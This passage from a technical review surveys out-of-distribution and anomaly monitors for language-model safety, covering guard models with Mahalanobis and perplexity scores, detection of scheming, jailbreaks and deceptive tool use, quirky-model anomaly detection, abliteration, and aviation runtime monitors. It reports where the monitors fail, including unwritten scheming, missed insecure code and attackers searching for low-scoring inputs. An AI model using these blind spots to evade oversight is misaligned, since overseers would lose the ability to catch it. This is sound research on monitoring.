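The gain from adding the Mahalanobis distance also depends on the threshold. In the appendix, adding it raised average recall from 33.7% to 34.9% at a threshold that flags 0.5% of safe conversations, and from 44.1% to 56.3% at one that flags 2%. These figures are less certain because the same table doesn't quite match the main results at the 1% threshold.

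The results on jailbreaks and scheming are the best evidence that OOD scores help detect unsafe behavior. But the scheming set is an easy test, because its conversations include the assistant's written reasoning, which describes its harmful goal. A model that planned the same thing without writing it down would give the detector less evidence.

Feng and colleagues tested an ensemble of five guard models, flagging a conversation if any of the five gave it a high enough score. The five models made nearly the same judgments, and average recall was 37.1%, lower than a single model's.

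### Larger guard models and more varied training

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with six base models from two families. The table shows average recall over all eight unsafe sets.

| Base model | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 38.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% |
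| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 32.9% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 43.0% | 40.8% |

The paper emphasizes that a small guard model with OOD detectors did better than a guard model 20 times larger without them. The two were nearly tied, though, at 36.7% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 36.0% for the 32-billion one. With either detector alone, the small model did worse than the large one.

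The claim doesn't hold in the Gemma family, where the 2-billion-parameter model with both detectors reached 34.8%, well below the 40.4% of the 27-billion model alone. Adding both detectors to the largest Gemma model gained only 0.4 points. Feng and colleagues suspect that they trained this model poorly because they used the same training settings for every size. The Mahalanobis distance alone improved all six guard models by 2.6 to 7.6 points, which is a more reliable result than the comparison across sizes.

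More varied training data might also teach a guard model to recognize new failures. To test this, Feng and colleagues added six of the seven OOD sets to the training data and measured recall on the remaining one. Some of the sets resemble each other, so higher recall alone would be weak evidence that variety helps. For comparison, they trained guard models with only one extra set each and counted a conversation as detected if any of them flagged it.

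With Gemma 2 9B, training on all six sets together raised recall on scheming from 58.4% to 81.6% and on hidden tool use from 23.5% to 40.7%, but lowered it on jailbreaks from 68.6% to 61.2%. Recall on the other four sets changed by less than three points. The comparison somewhat favors the separate models, because six models that each flag 1% of safe conversations can together flag up to 6%, so varied data may help slightly more than these differences show.

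### Missed code and flagged Swahili

On insecure code and both kinds of function-calling deception, no monitor in the main comparison exceeded 14.7% recall with any of the six base models. That result, on hidden tool use, came from a language model that Feng and colleagues prompted to rate how well conversations followed written rules. Overall, that model did worse than the guard model.

The threshold flags 1% of ordinary safe conversations, so an uninformative score would also flag about 1% of the insecure code. The guard model flagged 0.0%, and adding the Mahalanobis distance raised this only to 1.8%, so the monitor was almost useless for this kind of failure.

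Feng and colleagues found that perplexity failed on deceptive function calls because only a few tokens in these conversations were surprising, and averaging over the whole conversation diluted them. Mean pooling has the same problem. Perplexity helped more on sycophantic replies, where many of the flattering words were surprising.

To understand the Mahalanobis results, Feng and colleagues plotted the main principal components of the activations in the largest Qwen guard model. In-distribution conversations lay mostly along one line, running from safe to unsafe, and many OOD conversations were also close to it. They explain that a model's activations can lose distinctions that don't matter for its training set. A guard model trained only to separate safe from unsafe doesn't need to represent the difference between honest and dishonest reports of a function error. This would be the same kind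 of overlap as the one between cats and dogs in the three-class image classifier.

The explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because the pretrained model's activations, before any guard training, were no better at detecting these failures. Using its last-token activations, recall was 0.0% on insecure code and 1.8% on hidden tool use.

For that model, the distance raised recall by the most percentage points on jailbreaks (from 32.0% to 54.2%) and scheming (from 24.8% to 43.4%), and by 3.2 points on insecure code. Feng and colleagues also report that the distance helped most on the sets farthest from the line, such as insecure code, which is true of relative gains because these are large when recall starts near zero.

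The Swahili conversations gave the opposite result. With the Gemma 2 9B guard model, the share of these harmless conversations that each monitor flagged was:

- 0.0% for the guard model alone
- 10.9% with perplexity
- 98.4% with the Mahalanobis distance
- 97.8% with both

The distance correctly identified these conversations as unusual, because the reference set contained almost no Swahili. But the change of language affected the score far more than security holes did. A reviewer looking for harm would have received 492 pointless alerts from 500 conversations, while the same monitor missed more than 98% of the insecure code.

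Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data reduced the share of such conversations it flagged from 98.4% to 7.6%, without changing average recall on unsafe conversations. A few examples can have this much effect because Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction. Suppose 40,000 reference conversations have a variance of 0.01 along some direction, and the Swahili ones lie 10 units from the mean along it, which adds 10,000 to their squared distance. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data raises the variance to about 0.06, and the contribution falls to about 1,700.

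Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove these false positives once they have verified that the conversations are benign. That works for types of conversation that someone has noticed and checked. But the wider variance also makes the detector less sensitive to all other inputs that deviate in the same direction, including harmful conversations in Swahili, which the benchmark doesn't contain.

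### Mechanistic anomaly detection

A model can also change its behavior on an input that looks normal. For example, it might usually check a sum by adding the numbers but sometimes use a shortcut that is often wrong. When both methods give the same answer, a reader can't tell from the text which one the model used, but the activations might show it.

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag answers that come from an unusual internal process. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) attributes the concern behind it to Christiano and Xu (2022). The detector only has to notice that an unusual mechanism is active, not explain how the model works. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of networks, can then examine the case.

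Mechanistic anomaly detection is related to finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Backdoor detectors usually assume that the trigger is a rare word or pattern in the input, but mechanistic anomaly detection makes no assumption about what sets off the unusual behavior. It needs a set of trusted examples, on which people have checked the model's answers, and uses the model's internals on them as the reference.

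### Alice and Bob

Testing this requires a model known to switch between two ways of answering. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, 2023) built such models by fine-tuning language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when "Bob" appeared.

Mallen and colleagues used 12 sets of yes/no questions, each with its own rule for Bob's answers. In addition problems, Bob accepts a sum if it equals the true result with the first digit raised by one. When asked whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, he answers yes if it lies east of the prime meridian. These rules are meant to resemble plausible mistakes, and Bob and Alice agree on some questions. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each set separately, producing 96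 quirky models.

Their detector doesn't use raw activations. It works in four steps:

1. At every layer, train a probe on Alice's easy questions to predict her answer from the activations.
2. For each question, collect the outputs of all the probes into one list, with one number per layer.
3. Fit a Gaussian to these lists, again using only Alice's easy questions.
4. Score a new question by the Mahalanobis distance of its list from this Gaussian.

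The test is then whether Bob's hard questions score higher than Alice's. The hard and easy questions are the hardest and easiest quarters of each set. Both groups being compared are hard, so a detector can't succeed just by scoring harder questions higher than the reference ones.

The best probes had an average AUROC of 0.95 and were almost perfect on arithmetic, the hemisphere question and judging whether a review is positive. AUROC was lower on three sets where the models' answers as Bob hardly differed from their answers as Alice, which left little for a detector to find. On these sets, one of the two best probes scored 0.88 for capital cities, 0.83 for science questions and 0.79 for book authors.

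Every anomalous prompt contained the name "Bob" and no reference prompt did, so a detector could succeed by recognizing the name rather than any difference in how the model reached its answer.

### A broader test with varied names

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, by Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, addressed this by using 16 names that behave like Alice and 16 that behave like Bob. The reference set contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained hard questions with other names of both kinds, all new to the detector. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B's activations, the additional names did not make detection easier on any task except modular addition. On many tasks the AUROC fell considerably, which suggests that the original detectors relied partly on the name.

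Johnston and colleagues tested many kinds of internal measurements on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. One alternative to raw activations is attribution, which estimates how much each part of the network affects the answer. For each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, it estimates how the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits would change if the head's output were replaced by its average.

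The table shows AUROCs for both kinds of measurement, combined across layers. The score is the local outlier factor, a density-based method related to nearest-neighbor distance.

| Task | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attribution | Llama, activations | Llama, attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.896 |
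| Modular addition | 0.999 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| Squaring | not reported | 0.966 | 0.915 | 0.941 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.581 | 0.479 |
| Hemisphere | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.583 | 0.537 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.558 | 0.553 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.572 | 0.410 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.488 | 0.659 |
| Average | 0.846 | 0.850 | 0.762 | 0.730 |

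Detection was nearly perfect on most arithmetic tasks and unreliable on the rest. The Mahalanobis distance on activations gave similar averages, 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. Its results across tasks and layers correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor, so choosing between these two scores made little difference.

More elaborate features derived from the activations didn't help Johnston and colleagues either. They tried sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Counting the features that never appeared in the reference set gave an average AUROC of 0.737 on Llama, slightly worse than raw activations. Attribution provided more independent information. On Mistral, it detected the anomaly well in the sentence task, where activations did no better than chance. But simply joining attributions and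 activations into one list didn't improve the average result.

Llama's averages are low partly because they include three tasks (hemisphere, science questions and sentence implication) with no changed behavior to detect. The paper reports that Llama hadn't learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on the hard questions in these tasks. Without them, the average for Llama's activations rises from 0.762 to 0.843.

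Two other results are harder to explain away, because the score did not match the change in behavior. On city populations and sentiment, Llama did change its behavior for Bob-like names, but its activations gave AUROCs of only 0.581 and 0.488, close to chance. On modular addition, Mistral hardly changed its behavior, but the AUROC was 0.999.

Fine-tuning probably taught the model to group the names even when it didn't answer differently for the two groups, which would explain the modular addition result. The detector would then find a difference in who the prompt mentions, not in how the model works out its answer. Consistent with this, the Mahalanobis distance detected Bob-like prompts at least as well when Bob and Alice would give the same answer (0.828 on Mistral) as when they would give different ones (0.790). This doesn't rule out that the score detects unusual processes, since such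 a detector should also work when the answers agree, but it does mean that the score wasn't tracking wrong answers.

Johnston and colleagues also tested detectors that have access to the unlabeled test questions in advance. The best of these finds directions in which the new data vary more than the trusted data and gives them more weight in the distance. It raised the average AUROC to 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. This approach suits reviewing collected conversations later, but not catching an unusual answer the first time it appears. They conclude that such detectors may be useful where the stakes are low, and that high-stakes uses will likely need better detectors and better tests.

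### Angles from safe prompts

A third approach looks only at the prompt and asks whether a reference set of safe prompts is enough to detect harmful ones. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, measured this with a detector that reduces each prompt to one angle:

1. Run 200 safe prompts through the model and record the last token's activations at one layer.
2. Find c, the principal component of these activations with the most variance.
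3. For each prompt, compute the angle between its activation vector z and c.

θ = arccos( z · c / ‖z‖ )

4. Fit a one-dimensional Gaussian to the 200 angles, and score a new prompt by how unlikely its angle is.

The score is a Mahalanobis distance on a single feature, the angle. Apart from a constant, it equals half the squared number of standard deviations between the new angle and the average safe one. Since an angle doesn't depend on the vector's length, the method also removes differences in feature norm, as Mahalanobis++ does.

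The score treats angles that are too large and too small alike. This proved necessary because a detector that flagged only large angles would have generally ranked safe prompts as more suspicious than harmful ones in one of the models. In the chat version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, safe prompts averaged about 67 degrees and harmful ones 103. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, safe prompts averaged 101 degrees and harmful ones 75. Llorente-Saguer has no explanation for the reversal.

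The test compared 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, with 520 new safe prompts and 250 prompts from XSTest. The XSTest prompts are harmless but sound aggressive, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The experiments covered three versions of each Qwen model: the pretrained model, the instruction-tuned one, and an "abliterated" one without the direction in activation space that produces refusals.

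The AUROC for telling harmful prompts from ordinary safe ones was between 0.937 and 0.964 on all six versions. This still means many false alarms, since the reported precision implies that a threshold that catches 90% of the harmful prompts also flags between 7% and 13% of the ordinary ones. The AUROC for telling harmful prompts from the aggressive-sounding ones was 1.000 every time.

Removing the refusal direction (abliteration) hardly changed the results. For Qwen3.5, the AUROC was 0.950 with the direction and 0.952 without it. Llorente-Saguer takes this as evidence that models represent harmful intent separately from the mechanism that refuses harmful requests. If so, a detector could still work on a model after someone has undone its safety training.

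### Harm, topic or wording

The angle may instead be detecting the topic or phrasing of the prompts. The angles of harmful prompts varied very little, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 radians in the Qwen3.5 chat model, compared with 0.27 for safe prompts. Llorente-Saguer thinks the simplest explanation is that AdvBench prompts share a narrow sentence template, which gives them nearly identical activations at the last token, and calls this question the main empirical limitation of the work.

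Several results fit that explanation. The AUROC against ordinary prompts was above 0.88 at every layer, and in Qwen3.5 the AUROC against aggressive-sounding prompts was 1.000 at every layer. The first layers of a language model do little processing beyond the words themselves, so perfect separation there probably reflects the prompts' wording more than any representation of intent. A signal from a shared template would also survive abliteration, since removing the refusal direction doesn't change how the prompts are written.

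The XSTest comparison shows that the detector isn't just reacting to violent words, because the harmless prompts contain them too. But the detector could still be reacting to sentence structure rather than intent, since the two collections may differ in both.

Probes trained on labeled examples have the same problem. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious prompts mostly learn how instructions are phrased and certain trigger words. Once the researchers controlled for such patterns, the probes did poorly at telling malicious prompts from harmless ones. A detector fitted only to safe prompts has even less information about which differences matter than these probes, which were trained on malicious examples too. It flags any difference that is large enough, as MOOD's detector did with Swahili.

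Llorente-Saguer also used harmful data to choose the layer, picking the one with the highest AUROC on the evaluation prompts. AUROC varied by less than 0.08 across layers, so this choice can't account for much of the performance. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters and came from one developer.

A better test of whether the angle detects harm would pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, such as a request for instructions to make a poison and one for instructions to treat someone who has swallowed it. If the angle separated those pairs, topic and template could not explain the result. Llorente-Saguer proposes testing on JailbreakBench, a more varied collection. That would show whether the tight grouping is specific to AdvBench, but wouldn't by itself separate harm from topic.

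## Thresholds and what an unflagged input tells you

Whoever deploys an OOD score has to pick a threshold and then decide how far to trust the inputs that fall below it.

### Setting a threshold from reference data

A developer with no OOD examples can set the threshold by scoring reference inputs that were not used to fit the detector and picking the value that a chosen share of them reach. With 2,000 such inputs and a target of 1% false alarms, the threshold is the 20th-highest score. About 1% of new inputs from the same source will then reach the threshold, whatever the distribution of scores. Because the sample is finite, the true rate usually lies between about 0.6% and 1.4%. A target of 0.01% would need far more inputs, because even the highest of 2,000 scores corresponds to 0.05%.

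This procedure doesn't determine the miss rate. Suppose reference scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If the scores of unusual inputs follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 4, the detector misses 4.7% of those inputs. With a mean of 1 it misses 91%, and with a mean of −0.5 it misses 99.8%. The reference scores are identical in all three cases, so you can't tell from them which case applies.

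The false-alarm rate also holds only for harmless inputs that resemble the reference set. The Mahalanobis monitor in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* flagged nearly all of the harmless Swahili conversations.

### Do examples of threats help?

A developer might hope to do better by adding some examples of unusual inputs when choosing the threshold. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested this with 24 monitors, which combined three image datasets, two networks and four scores: Mahalanobis distance, energy, softmax confidence and Outside-the-Box. The monitors had to catch the classifier's errors under nine threats, which covered new classes, altered images and adversarial images. For each threat, they chose the threshold on four sets of images:

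- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the threat that the monitor would face
- familiar images and examples of the other eight threats
- familiar images and examples of all nine

Even the first set requires labels, because the method depends on knowing which familiar images the classifier got wrong. The chosen threshold maximized either the F1 score or the g-mean, which is the square root of the product of the share of errors caught and the share of correct predictions accepted. In 116 of 864 runs, maximizing the F1 score set the threshold so low that the monitor rejected every image. Repeating examples from the rarer group until the two groups were roughly balanced reduced the problem.

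Thresholds were best when the threat was known in advance. When it was unknown, examples of other threats didn't help, and it was better to use familiar images alone, with the g-mean. Adding the right threat to a mixture of eight others made no significant difference either, probably because the others outnumbered it. These conclusions come from tests on rankings, so they show which approach was more consistently better but not by how much.

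In one example, the monitor uses the Mahalanobis distance on a CIFAR-10 ResNet to detect FGSM, a simple adversarial attack. The AUROC is 0.848 in every row, so only the threshold differs.

| Images used to choose the threshold | Errors caught | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar only | 90.9% | 31.9% |
| Familiar and FGSM | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Familiar and the eight other threats | 61.3% | 15.7% |

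The other threats included images that scored as very unusual but the classifier labeled correctly. Avoiding false alarms on those images raised the threshold, so the monitor missed more of the FGSM errors. Dang and colleagues chose this case because the threshold mattered a great deal, so typical differences are smaller.

In the same study, the common rule of accepting 95% of correct predictions caught fewer errors than thresholds tuned with the g-mean. It also had worse F1 scores, although it rejected fewer correct predictions.

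### How many alarms are real

Even a well-chosen threshold produces mostly false alarms when harmful inputs are rare. Suppose an assistant receives a million inputs, 1,000 of them harmful. The monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1% and catches 45% of harmful inputs, roughly the average for MOOD's combined monitors. It would flag 450 harmful inputs and 9,990 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
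|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,440 | 989,560 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4.3% of flagged inputs are harmful, so reviewers read about 23 of them for each harmful one they find. Flags are still useful, because a flagged input is 43 times as likely to be harmful as a random one. The absence of a flag is much less informative. It lowers the probability that an input is harmful from 0.10% to about 0.056% (550 in 989,560).

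If p is the share of harmful inputs, r the share of them that the monitor catches and a the false-alarm rate, then for rare harm

risk of an unflagged input ≈ p · (1 − r) / (1 − a)

Since a is small, the reduction depends almost entirely on r. Cutting the risk tenfold would require a monitor that catches about 90% of harmful inputs.

Both rates can be worse in practice. If 10,000 of the harmless inputs are in a language missing from the reference set and the monitor flags 98% of them, the alarms nearly double to about 20,100, and only 2.2% are real. If all the harmful inputs are of a kind that the monitor catches only 1.8% of the time, as MOOD's did with insecure code, an unflagged input has a 0.099% chance of being harmful, almost the same as before the check.

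### From a low score to tested behavior

People may want an unflagged input to license a stronger conclusion: the model behaved well on the tested inputs, this input scores low, so the model will treat it as it treated them. This inference needs four premises:

1. The reference set is the set of inputs on which people tested the model.
2. The layer that the detector uses carries what drives the behavior.
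3. Inputs with similar activations get similar outputs.
4. Behavior doesn't change sharply between neighboring points.

Treating an unflagged input as similar to the tested inputs assumes that the detector's reference set is the tested set. A developer can make this true by collecting activations on the test inputs, but this brings back the problem of estimating a large covariance matrix from a small sample. Most detectors use training data instead. MOOD's distance, for example, measures how closely an input resembles the conversations that trained the guard model, not the inputs anyone tested.

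The tests also limit what we can conclude from a low score. If a model passes all 1,000 of its safety tests, its failure rate on inputs from the same source could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certificates that bound the failure rate within a defined range of conditions, with a monitor that triggers a fallback outside it. Its example is a failure rate of one in a billion at 99% confidence, which takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ tests without a failure when the sample size is calculated from Hoeffding's inequality. An exact calculation for failure-free tests reduces this to 4.6 billion, still far more than anyone runs on a chat assistant.

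**The layer carries what drives the behavior.** In a decoder-only language model, the last layer's activations at the final token completely determine the next token's probabilities, so this premise is true there, but only for that one token. The rest of the reply also depends on the activations of earlier tokens at every layer, and a detector that uses one vector ignores most of these.

The evidence on language models is mixed. The activations of the "quirky" models usually revealed a change of rule on arithmetic questions, but not always on others. MOOD measures distance in the guard model's activations, not the assistant's, so it can't show how the assistant processed the input.

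If a network's last layer is linear, two inputs whose feature vectors are close enough have similar logits. The Euclidean distance between their logits is at most the Euclidean distance between their feature vectors times the largest singular value of the weight matrix.

An unflagged input can have a Mahalanobis score typical of the reference inputs without being near any of them. If the reference features are Gaussian with m dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance from a reference input to the mean averages m, while the squared distance between two reference inputs averages 2m. With 512 features, a typical reference input is about 23 units from the mean but 32 from another reference input.

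Nearest-neighbor distance fits the inference better because it identifies which tested inputs the new one resembles, and a reviewer can read them. But resemblance is a weak guide to output quality. Ren and colleagues found that, among familiar BBC articles, distance had almost no relation to the quality of a model's summaries.

A network's behavior can change sharply between nearly identical inputs. A classifier picks the class with the largest logit, so if "cat" has 5.01 and "dog" has 5.00, raising the "dog" logit by 0.02 reverses the label. Attackers exploit such boundaries when they make adversarial images. A single token can also change the rest of a language model's reply, for example when the reply starts with "Yes" instead of "No", and a backdoor's trigger may be only a small part of the input.

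The lack of a flag doesn't show that the model will handle a particular input correctly, but it supports a weaker claim about groups of inputs. Models tend to make fewer errors on familiar inputs, as Guérin and colleagues found when they brightened a classifier's test images. If new unflagged inputs come from the same source as the tested ones, the model should fail on them about as often as it did in testing. An attacker who searches for low-scoring harmful inputs breaks that condition.

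A developer could measure how far the premises hold for a particular model by using half of the test inputs as the reference set. On the other half, and on inputs from new sources, the developer would check how often the model behaves differently than it does on the nearest reference inputs, with separate rates for low-scoring and high-scoring inputs.

### Runtime monitoring in aviation

Aviation regulators make the same inference, because they approve a system based on tests before it meets new inputs in flight. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), calls for evidence that an AI system works safely "within its declared operational domain" and suggests that authorities ask how applicants will detect drifting data and unexpected behavior after deployment. EASA's detailed material is still in draft, including specifications proposed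 in November 2025 and a concept paper from June 2026. Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, list two checks from certification guidance, monitoring the environmental conditions during operation and checking whether they match the training distribution.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by what they look for:

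- **Operating conditions:** whether the system is being used as its designers intended, such as on a landing approach within certain angles.
- **Unusual data:** whether the input differs from the training data, judged from the input alone.
- **Model scope:** whether the model's activations or outputs suggest that it is making an error.

Under this scheme, Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbor distance and energy are all model-scope monitors. Odd activations may come from an unusual input or from the model processing an ordinary input incorrectly, and the scores don't distinguish between these causes.

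They tested one monitor of each kind on a small network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The first checks the aircraft's position and attitude. The second checks four properties of the image, including brightness and the amount of edges, against the training images. The third checks whether the network's activations fall inside boxes drawn around the activations from its correct detections. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of runways that weren't in the training data. The middle columns give shares of all images, and the last column is calculated from them.

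| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unusual data | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasize that the three monitors complement one another, together catching about half of the errors. But the monitors also reject 41% of all images. They catch 9.7 percentage points of error, while rejecting the same share at random would catch 8.2, so an accepted image is only slightly safer than an unmonitored one. The monitors were deliberately simple, and the researchers say such systems reject too many good results for safety-critical use.

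The activation monitor did badly on corrupted images. Under the heaviest random noise, the network erred on 81.6% of images, and the monitor missed 94% of those errors. Most of these images passed as familiar even though the network behaved very differently than in ordinary tests. This may be because the monitor checks the activations of detected runways, so it has few activations to check when the network detects none. The unusual-data monitor rejected all of these noisy images, but it also rejected too many images in other conditions. In medium fog, where the network's error rate rose only to 26.1%, it rejected 79% of the images, most of which the network had processed correctly.

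A different approach is to check that the features a model relies on are present, instead of looking for anything unusual. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, propose this for a vision transformer that locates the corners of a runway. EASA's guidance calls for monitoring a system's input, its output and its internal picture of the situation, and they argue that the last of these lacks an established method. Their monitor works in four steps:

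1. Break the network's activations down into combinations of 512 learned directions, called atoms, with at most eight active at a time.
2. Label an atom "contentful" if it is active about equally often in images from four sources, two simulators and two satellite services. Label it "stylistic" if it depends on the source.
3. Check which atoms the network's output relies on.
4. Train a simple classifier to decide, from the list of active atoms, whether an image contains what the network needs. Each active atom can only raise the classifier's trust, and without any, the default is to reject.

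About 82% of the output's reliance fell on contentful atoms. This measure doesn't identify the better model, however, since a version trained from scratch reached 80% with a median error of 3.2 pixels, against 1.9.

The classifier used only 34 of the 512 atoms and had an AUROC of 0.96. But the images it had to reject were crops that left out all four runway corners, so the test shows that the monitor can detect whether a runway is present, not that it catches errors on images that contain one. The classifier also trained on examples of those crops, unlike a detector fitted only to reference data.

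Valentin and colleagues call an input out-of-model-scope when the required features are missing, whereas Guérin and colleagues use the term for inputs that the model gets wrong. Valentin and colleagues' monitor starts from the features that the output uses, which addresses the premise that the layer carries what drives the behavior. They present it as a complement to Mahalanobis monitors, with the advantage that it reports which features are missing. However, the labels given to atoms depend on the choice of image sources. If all four sources show only clear skies, an atom that responds to clear skies is labeled contentful, and its absence in bad weather could look like a missing runway feature.
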